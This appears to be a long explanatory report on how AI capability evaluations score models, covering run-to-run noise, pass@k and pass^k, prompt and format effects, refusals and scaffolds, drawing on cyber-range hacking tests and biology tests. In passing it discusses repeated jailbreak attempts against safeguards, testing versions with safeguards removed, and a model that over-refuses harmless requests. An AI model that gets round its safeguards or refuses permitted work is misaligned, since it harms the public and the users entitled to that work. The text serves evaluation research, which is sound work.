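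The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also uses much longer tasks, in which a model attacks a simulated computer network called a "cyber range". One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, two evaluators who each ran one attempt would have disagreed 42% of the time about whether the model could complete the task.

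Partial progress gives more information than success or failure alone, but it also varies between runs. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. An evaluator who saw only one of the failed attempts might have thought the two models were about equally capable.

Ten attempts still leave wide uncertainty. For 3 successes out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%. The AI Security Institute reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. The new version may well be better, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time.

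Long tests cost more to repeat, so evaluators tend to repeat them less. On The Last Ones, some older models had 15 attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens but only 5 with a limit of 100 million. The AI Security Institute has since released optstop, a tool which it says keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This suits test sets with many tasks that a model always or never solves.

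### Zero Energy

In some tests, the result is so clear that noise hardly matters. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, which simulates a company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished; an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

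For 12 successes out of 12, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%. Even if the true rate were 76%, another 12 attempts would produce fewer than six successes only about 1% of the time. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted attempt as a failure would give 11 out of 12, which would hardly change the conclusion. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

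The attempts still differed greatly in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model evidently had enough skill and time to succeed by slower routes as well as faster ones. At these prices, 12 attempts cost roughly $2,000, which is little for a range that took five months to build.

Repeating the test could not correct for conditions that all the attempts shared. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The time allowed also mattered. With a limit of 15 hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts would have failed unless it had worked faster. GPT-6 Astra's median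 was 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have stopped most of its attempts before they succeeded.

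## One attempt or many: how success is counted

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy on every attempt, so it would have passed under any rule for counting successes. When a model succeeds on only some attempts, its score depends on how many attempts it gets and how the evaluator combines the results.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k and pass^k are expected values, which an evaluator has to estimate from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model makes n attempts at each of N tasks and succeeds cᵢ times on task i. The standard estimates are

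pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. C(n, k) is therefore the number of groups of k that the evaluator could pick from the n attempts. C(n − cᵢ, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures, and C(cᵢ, k) is the number that contain only successes. Both formulas average over the N tasks. When k is 1, both give the ordinary average success rate.

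Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Those attempts form 45 possible pairs. At least one attempt succeeded in 24 of the pairs, so the estimated pass@2 is 53%. Both attempts succeeded in 3 of them, so the estimated pass^2 is 7%. The estimated pass@5 is 92%, and the estimated pass^5 is zero.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the pass@k formula for models that write code, where automatic tests can pick out a correct program. *τ-bench* (2024) added pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent must handle the same request correctly every time.

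The standard formula for pass@k is right on average for any n of at least k. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, uses the observed success rate, c/n, but gives too low a figure on average. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its true pass@5 is 97%, but the simpler formula averages 89% when n is 5. The standard formula can still give noisy estimates, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that a stable estimate needs n to be reasonably large relative to k.

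### How k moves a score across a cutoff

In the 20-task example, the model always solves five tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of ten others. In five attempts, it has a 31/32 chance of solving any one of those ten at least once and a 1/32 chance of solving it every time. It therefore solves an average of 14.7 tasks by pass@5, 10 by pass@1 and 5.3 by pass^5. The table also shows the results that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for two models on SWE-bench Verified, with each model's tasks and scaffold unchanged.

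| Measure | 20-task example | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^5 | 27% | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass@1 | 50% | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5 | 73% | 52.9% | 76.2% |

Whether the model crosses the example's 60% cutoff depends only on the choice of k. Two attempts are enough, because pass@2 is 62.5%. DeepSWE-preview would likewise cross a 45% cutoff by pass@5 but not by the other two measures.

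As with other differences in setup, more runs would not settle the disagreement. If an evaluator estimates pass@5 from five attempts per task, the example model falls short of the cutoff about once in 6,000 evaluations, while an evaluator who uses pass^5 will almost never see the model cross it.

Pass@5 can't be calculated from pass@1 alone. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

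Tests of hacking ability show a similar gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI and cybersecurity company Irregular, gives results for ten long attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, but it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It would therefore pass a 75% cutoff on the second measure but not on the first.

The rule for counting success can also change which of two models looks more capable. In Irregular's set of 22 shorter challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 20, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the company's earlier card for Sol. But Astra had the higher average success rate in two of the set's three groups.

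A large k can hide real differences too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol card reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. An evaluator who recorded only whether each model succeeded at least once would rate them equal.

### The best of several runs

Some evaluators run a whole test several times and report the highest score. This gives a lower figure than pass@k, which combines successes from different runs. In the 20-task example, the best of five runs solves 11.8 tasks on average, while the five runs together solve 14.7.

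Picking the best run can still change the verdict. If a single run crosses the cutoff with probability p, the best of R runs crosses it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. In the example, this probability is 17% for one run, 61% for five and 85% for ten, although the average of the same ten runs would cross the cutoff only about once in 25,000 evaluations.

The gain from picking the best run shrinks as a test gets longer, because scores vary less from run to run. With 500 tasks in the same proportions, the best of five runs would score about 52% on average, but pass@5 would still be 73%. DeepSWE-preview's best run out of ten scored 37.0%, far below its pass@5 of 52.9%.

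Published descriptions do not always make clear which of the two an evaluator used. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a pass@4 of 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 tasks in which a model works out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI must have counted each task as solved if any of the four attempts solved it, but the card's description of the figure, "maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", could also mean the best of four full runs. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's score for a single attempt as 88.0%. With 262 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can be at most 2.0 points, so the best of four full runs would average about 90%, well below the reported 99.2%.

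### Several submissions within one attempt

A test may also let a model submit several answers during a single attempt. The model keeps its notes and files between submissions, so a later answer can build on an earlier one.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps. The researchers, most of them at the AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI under two rules. Under the first, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. Under the second, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each attempt allowed up to 999 submissions but ended early if the model kept submitting nearly the same answer.

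Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The models answered about 24% of the questions correctly on their first submission. Further submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without, so a model with these average scores would cross a 40% cutoff only with feedback. On the other four task sets, feedback increased the gain by only 2.2 to 4.0 points. Of these four differences, only the one on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, was statistically significant. One likely reason feedback helped less is that the models could run code to check their work on the programming and mathematics tasks, whereas they had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

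Even the rule without feedback was generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right and didn't have to pick out the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the task sets. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some task sets, so a person without an answer key could get part of the benefit of multiple attempts.

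Pass@k does not account for token use, although k attempts can use up to k times as many tokens as one. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also divided one fixed token budget among ten shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the share rose by less than three percentage points, and three of the newest models did worse than with one long attempt.

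An agent may also organise its own retries. When OpenAI's experts tested GPT-6 Astra on a hardened browser, the model could use up to 64 subagents (helper agents that can work in parallel). It produced a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. The test counts as one attempt, although Astra may have failed many times within it.

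### How developers and institutes count

OpenAI uses different rules for different tests, even within cybersecurity. The table lists rules from OpenAI's two 2026 system cards, Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, and publications by the AI Security Institute and Irregular.

| Evaluator | Test | How it counts success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | CVE-Bench: attacks on web applications | pass@1, estimated from 3 attempts per task |
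| OpenAI, July 2026 | SEC-Bench Pro: finding flaws in browser engines | pass@1 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | ExploitBench: exploiting known browser flaws | Results pooled from 5 attempts per task |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | SRE-Bench: analysing programs without source code | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | MLE-Bench Revised: machine learning competitions | Up to 3 submissions, with the score shown after each |
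| Anthropic, November 2025 | 45 hard programming tasks | Pass rate averaged over 10 trials |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Hacking challenges | Success rate, usually over 5 to 10 attempts per task |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | The Last Ones | Number of attempts that reach the end, often out of 10 |
| Irregular, 2026 | CyScenarioBench | Average success rate, and number of scenarios solved at least once |

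A model's score on ExploitBench depends on how its attempts are combined. For each flaw, the benchmark checks 16 stages of an exploit, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. In July, OpenAI counted all the different stages that a model reached across its five attempts. If two attempts each reached eight stages and had six in common, the model got credit for ten. By September, a model also got full marks for a flaw if any one attempt ran code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI notes that this change and new infrastructure raised scores slightly. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% therefore means that it exploited every flaw at least once in five attempts, but it may still have failed in many of them.

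Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports one attempt per task for SWE-Bench Pro but gives no number for Terminal-Bench, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Both are general programming tests, so Google may count differently when it tests for dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 system cards, papers, leaderboards and other sources, and found that 34 did not state the number of attempts per task and 28 did not state how many submissions an attempt allowed.

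Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. An evaluator could also publish the number of attempts and successes for each task. Anyone could then calculate pass@k and pass^k for every k up to the number of attempts, and two evaluators with different rules could compare their results directly.

### Which count fits which threat

Pass@k is a good match for an attacker who can recognise success and retry cheaply. Someone who wants to break into a browser can install the same browser, test each exploit on it and discard the failures without anyone noticing. The right k is then the number of attempts the attacker can afford. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a probability q of at least one success takes

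k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. For a 95% chance of success, that is 9 attempts when p is 30% and 299 when p is 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, and at that price 299 attempts would cost about $50,000, which a state or a large criminal group could easily pay.

An evaluator who makes ten attempts cannot measure how a model would do over 299. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, there is about a 90% chance that all ten will fail. Ten failures would also be the result if the model lacked a necessary skill and could never succeed. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs more attempts or evidence of partial progress.

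Pass@1 is more suitable when an attacker has only one chance. For example, an intruder in a closely watched network may lose access after one mistake. OpenAI gives a related reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench: a model that succeeds consistently may escape defences that detect many attempts. Reliability also makes an attack cheaper.

Biological tasks are also often closer to a single attempt, because experiments are slow and expensive, and a novice may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. OpenAI's test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols has a cutoff of 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with PhDs. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as successes. It might have exceeded the cutoff with several attempts per question, but a fair comparison would have to give the scientists extra attempts too.

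Pass^k is useful for testing safeguards. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker tries n times to talk the model into giving harmful help, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. The defender's pass^k is 1 minus the attacker's pass@k. A model that withstands 99% of independent attacks has only a 37% chance of withstanding all of 100 attacks. Pass^k is also relevant to thresholds for automated research, since a company that has to check and redo much of a model's work hasn't replaced its researchers.

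If evaluators are unsure which kind of attacker to expect, a large k is the more cautious choice for ruling out a capability. A model that fails even with many attempts and a perfect checker is unlikely to succeed with less help.

### Where many attempts overstate ability

Guessing alone can produce a high pass@k. OpenAI has a test of practical laboratory knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions, four options each, and a cutoff of 80%. With one attempt per question, random guessing would score 25% on average. With six attempts (pass@6), it would average 82% and usually cross the cutoff. Feedback makes this worse, because a model that learns whether each answer was right can rule out the wrong options and will always find the right one by its fourth attempt.

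McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic for tasks where something outside the model can already check the answer, such as running code or a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. In a hacking challenge, the model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret text, but a novice has no comparable way to confirm that a biological protocol will work.

Pass@k can also mislead when a failed attempt changes the target. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the standard formulas are valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Evaluators can restore a simulated network after each failure, but an attacker on a real network cannot. Suppose each attack succeeds 30% of the time and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of at least one success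 in five attempts would be 83% in the test but only 46% on the real network.

More attempts also give a faulty checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failures, a model that can never do the task has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Similarly, more attempts give a model more chances to remember an answer. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the program. Because one success in five attempts earns full marks, the model needs to remember a working exploit only once.

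## Prompt wording, answer format and refusals

A faulty checker can also reject right answers, and how often it does may depend on the prompt. For example, software that looks for a letter in brackets, such as "(C)", may mark a right answer wrong if a small change to the prompt leads the model to write out the text of option C instead.

Prompt wording can lower a score either because the model does worse or because the grader fails to recognize correct answers. Only worse performance would matter to an attacker, who can read the answer in any format.

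### Large swings from small changes

Early language models could only continue a text, so evaluators often put a few worked examples before each question as a pattern for the model to continue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common ways to score the answers. Exact matching searches the model's output for the expected answer in a fixed form. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and takes the most probable one as its choice, without the model writing anything.

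Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Accuracy still varied with format in larger models, with more worked examples, and after training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so comparing two models in a single arbitrary format could favour either.

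### How much came from crude grading

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models with 12 versions of the instructions for each test. It scored their answers both by conventional rules and by having another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

Most of the swings disappeared when a language model judged the answers. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, the conventional scoring rules already counted different ways of writing the same expression as equivalent, and their scores were about as steady as the judge's.

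Wording still affected individual answers. In a sample checked by people, all 12 prompts gave the same result, right or wrong, on only 73% of questions. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average. On some of the other questions, the model may have been nearly tied between answers, so that any small change in the input could change its choice.

Log-likelihood scoring remains sensitive to answer wording in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters and found that offering several wordings of the correct option, but not of the wrong ones, raised scores by 5 to 9 points.

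Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One prompt only asked the question, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and one required a single-letter answer. Across the prompts, the scores of the six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, varied by at most 0.8 points. These models all scored above 93%, so they had little room to improve, but the two small models scored around 60% and still varied by at most 1.5 points. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of the small models had scored 53% with one prompt and 70% with another. An evaluator who had only the shorter test could easily have mistaken chance for a large prompt effect.

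Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded each question about 20 times and tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On average, a model answered 74.7% of the questions correctly in some versions but not in others.

That gap resembles the one between pass@k and pass^k, and it can be large even when rewording doesn't change the average score. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 93.4% of one set of maths problems correctly in the original wording but only 38.2% in every version. A model with an independent 95.5% chance of answering each of 21 versions correctly would also get all of them right only 38% of the time. Thakur and colleagues asked each version once, so they can't tell whether an answer changed because of the wording or would have changed anyway. They also relied on language models, without human checks, to confirm that a rewording kept the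 same correct answer.

Some rewordings probably did lower accuracy. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 11.7% for adding white space. But evaluators who use the same task set also use the same question wording. They are more likely to differ in the instructions around the questions, which Hua et al. and Ku varied.

Even a small prompt effect matters when a score is close to the cutoff, because averaging more runs does not remove it. In Hua and colleagues' science test, with a language model as judge, the standard deviation across prompts was about 0.4 to 2 points. Suppose it is one point, the standard deviation between runs is 1.5, and the model's mean is one point below the cutoff. Two evaluators who each choose a prompt independently and make one run will disagree about whether the model reaches the cutoff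 41% of the time, compared with 38% if they share a prompt. If each averages nine runs, they will disagree 30% of the time with different prompts and 4% with the same one.

### Multiple choice or free answers

Whether a model chooses from a list or writes its own answer can matter more than the prompt's wording. Gringras (2026) measured this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study with preregistered main hypotheses and analysis. He tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,617 questions about bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 62,808 responses. Gringras analysed 60,112 of them after exclusions.

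Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in a scaffold that let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, and 75.0% in one where a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Both scaffolds' differences from direct questioning were within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. The rate fell to 68.6% in the third scaffold, called map-reduce, which split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the results.

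In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) summarises Gringras's study as finding that scaffolds have small effects once the answer format is held constant. That summary fits two of the three scaffolds. The third, map-reduce, changed the format because the calls that answered parts of a question rarely included the list of options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. Format therefore explains much of the drop for some models. The average effects also don't show how much models differed. On the sycophancy questions, for example, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

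In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both formats. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
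| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free-form ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and grading. The ranking of models also changed, with GPT-5.2 resisting sycophancy best in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 in free-form answers.

None of these questions tested a dangerous capability, and the gaps may be larger or smaller on questions that do. The general knowledge questions are the closest to a test of hazardous biology or chemistry, and with a cutoff of 80%, changing their answer format would have reversed the verdict. A list of options lets a model recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, or rule out the others. Some questions also make little sense without their options. When Gringras removed three of these from the 50 general knowledge questions, the gap under direct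 questioning fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points. A cutoff based on experts' scores on a multiple-choice test is fair only to models that take the test in the same form.

Errors in extracting answers can be larger than any of these effects. While testing other scaffolds, Gringras found a false gap of 48 points caused by a bug in the answer-extraction rule. He caught the bug by reading the raw responses alongside their scores.

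### When a model refuses

A model that declines a hazardous task usually gets the same zero as one that cannot do it. If it succeeds on a share q of the tasks it tries, and refuses a share r of all tasks regardless of difficulty, its score is

q(1 − r)

With q at 60% and a cutoff of 50%, the model falls below the cutoff once it refuses more than one task in six.

Refusal rates differ by more than 90 percentage points across the 52 models that SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares on biology requests they should refuse from the general public. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful requests and completed fewer harmful tasks than other models. This result reflects the model's caution and is weak evidence about its skill. Refusal rates also depend on the setup. In Gringras's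 study, GPT-5.2 refused 57.1% of harmless requests when asked directly but 37.1% in the map-reduce scaffold.

An evaluator can count refusals as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out. A model that refuses 30% of tasks and succeeds on 60% of the rest would score 42%, 72% or 60% respectively, so this choice would determine whether it reaches a 50% cutoff. The choice did not affect the result for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The model's two published scores imply that it refused only about 4% of the questions, and it fell well short of the cutoff under all three rules.

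Leaving refusals out of the score is accurate only if the refused tasks are as hard as the others. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of breaking into computer systems, instead reruns any attempt that ends in a refusal. Only 6 of 648 attempts at writing or revising exploits had to be rerun.

Partial refusals are harder to spot than flat refusals. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from flat refusals towards "safe-completions", in which a model may give whatever help is safe. In tests for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy for a hacking challenge without attempting it. It solved none of the eight hardest challenges in one set, while three other models solved one each. Meta suspects that these "soft refusals" contributed to the lower score, but a difference of one success could also be chance.

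Software that searches for typical refusal phrases can misread such answers. Gringras compared one such detector with a language model judge and found only weak agreement between the two. Relying on the detector would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. Anthropic tests such versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In one Anthropic trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. If Claude had refused to help, the two groups might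 have done equally well, and the trial would have missed any help the model could give.

An outside evaluator who has only the public version may therefore find a model below a threshold when its developer finds it above. Tests of the public version show what ordinary users can get from the product, while tests of the helpful-only version show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The latter tests are especially important for open-weight models, because others can retrain them. Meta nevertheless left such retraining out of its tests because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This probably made little difference to its knowledge tests, where its model refused almost nothing.

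### Has wording alone changed a verdict?

There appears to be no published case in which wording alone moved a current model across a published cutoff. The nearest example is in Meta's report, which covers tests of Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta tried six system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a question. The table shows results for three of the four biology tests. On the fourth, the model scored below human experts with every prompt.

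| Test | Lowest score | No system prompt | Highest score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 20.2% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| Human pathogens | 28.9% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | 28.8% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 33.0% |

On the first two tests, whether the model scored above or below the experts depended on the prompt. Three of the prompts told the model to act as an expert or a panel of experts, and none of these did better than no system prompt on any test.

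Meta judged the model mainly by comparing it with other open-weight models, and did not use the experts' scores as cutoffs. No prompt brought the model close to the best of the comparison models, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 40.7% in virology and 48.1% on human pathogens, so a different prompt probably would not have changed Meta's conclusion.

Chance may also explain much of the spread. The virology test has 101 questions, and Meta's main tests repeated it about seven times. If Meta ran it as many times for each prompt, the highest and lowest scores from six equally good prompts could differ by up to about 4 points on average, which is roughly the range in the table.

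The lack of a known case is weak evidence that wording never matters, because when a developer publishes the score from only one prompt, readers can't check whether another would change the result. Trying several prompts and reporting the best score, as Meta does, guards against an unlucky choice of prompt, but it biases the score upward just as reporting the best of several runs does. Even if the choice among the six prompts made no real difference, the best virology score would be up to about 2 points above the model's true average.

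## Scaffolds, tools and tuning effort

After a model reads the prompt, the scaffold determines which tools it can use, how much of their output it sees, and whether anything checks a step before it takes effect. Two evaluators using the same tasks and prompt can still build very different scaffolds, and one may spend weeks improving a scaffold that the other uses unmodified.

### Three scaffolds, one task

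Suppose a model gets the source code of a small program and has to find an input that crashes it. The program reads a number from the input and, without checking it, uses it as the length of the text that follows, so an impossible length will crash the program.

The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, is a loop. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes it as the model taking an action, seeing the result and repeating. Here the model might open the code, notice that the program copies text, and try a very long input. The program doesn't crash. The scaffold adds that result to what the model has read so far, and the model goes back to the code, spots the length field and tries an impossible value. The program crashes, and the model submits that input. The scaffold doesn't prevent the model from trying fifty long inputs first, so avoiding that depends on the model's own judgement.

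A planner-executor scaffold splits the work between two copies of the model. The planner writes a plan without using any tools. The plan might be to list every place where the program copies text and try long inputs at each. The executor, a fresh copy of the model, then receives the plan and carries it out with tools. The plan can keep the executor on task, but the planner wrote it before running anything, so an executor that follows it too closely may never test something the plan left out, such as the length field.

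METR's scaffold Triframe rates candidate actions before running any of them. At each step, the same model acts as an advisor that suggests a strategy, several actors that propose actions, and several raters that compare the proposals. If the task is to find a flaw in a program, one actor might propose trying a long input and another might propose searching the code for every use of the length field. If the raters prefer the search, the scaffold runs only the search. The model may find the flaw sooner this way, but each action takes many more calls to the model.

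If one proposal is a mistake 20% of the time, three independent proposals are all mistakes only 0.8% of the time. Triframe can get its error rate that low only if its raters always recognise a good proposal. Raters that chose at random would leave the error rate at 20%. Proposals from the same model also tend to contain the same mistakes, so all three will probably be wrong more than 0.8% of the time.

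OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used scaffolds for programming, are closer to ReAct. Codex adds a better tool for editing files, and Claude Code can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both give the model much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list.

### What tools added in 2024

The crash-finding task resembles some tasks in Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), an early set of hacking tests. Models received a program's whole source code and had to reply with a single input, without using tools or writing out their reasoning. None did well, and Meta concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt software exploitation "in their present states".

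Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reran two groups of these tests in a scaffold called Naptime. The model could now take up to 16 steps to browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime checked each solution automatically. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, all from Google's runs. A perfect score is 1.00.

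| Test | Attempts per task | Meta's prompt, no tools | Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Memory corruption | 20 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy solution removed | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, easy solution removed | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to send just enough text to overwrite a neighbouring value in memory. Scripts and a debugger make it much easier to calculate the right amount, and the model did far worse in 20 attempts without them than in one attempt with them. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would have crossed the threshold with these tools but not without them.

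On the memory corruption tests, Naptime added only four points when the model had one attempt per task, but much more when it had 20. Meta had also accidentally left an easy way to crash some of the programs. After Google removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Google's headline figures mix these causes. The reported rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows compares Meta's published score with the best of at least ten attempts. On memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, not the 0.24 from which Google reports a rise to 0.76. Better crash detection alone doubled the 0.16 to 0.32.

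Weaker models gained less from the same tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.04 on buffer overflows with Naptime and one attempt, compared with 0.01 without Naptime. The prompt was part of the problem because it did not mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

Glazunov and Brand concluded that with the right tools, models could do basic vulnerability research, but they thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. The rerun overturned Meta's result on the test, but the two companies disagreed much less about how dangerous the models were at the time.

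### How much working scaffolds differ

Naptime compared models with tools to models without them. Evaluators now routinely give models tools, but they disagree about how much it still matters which working scaffold they use.

In June 2026, Starace reported large differences on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The experiment tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions. Two of the scaffolds were ReAct and a planner with an executor. In the third, a planner splits up the task, an actor does the parts and a rater reviews progress. Unlike Triframe's raters, this rater judges work the actor has already done.

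The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions.

| Model | Gap, counting errors as failures | Gap, leaving out attempts hit by a software defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

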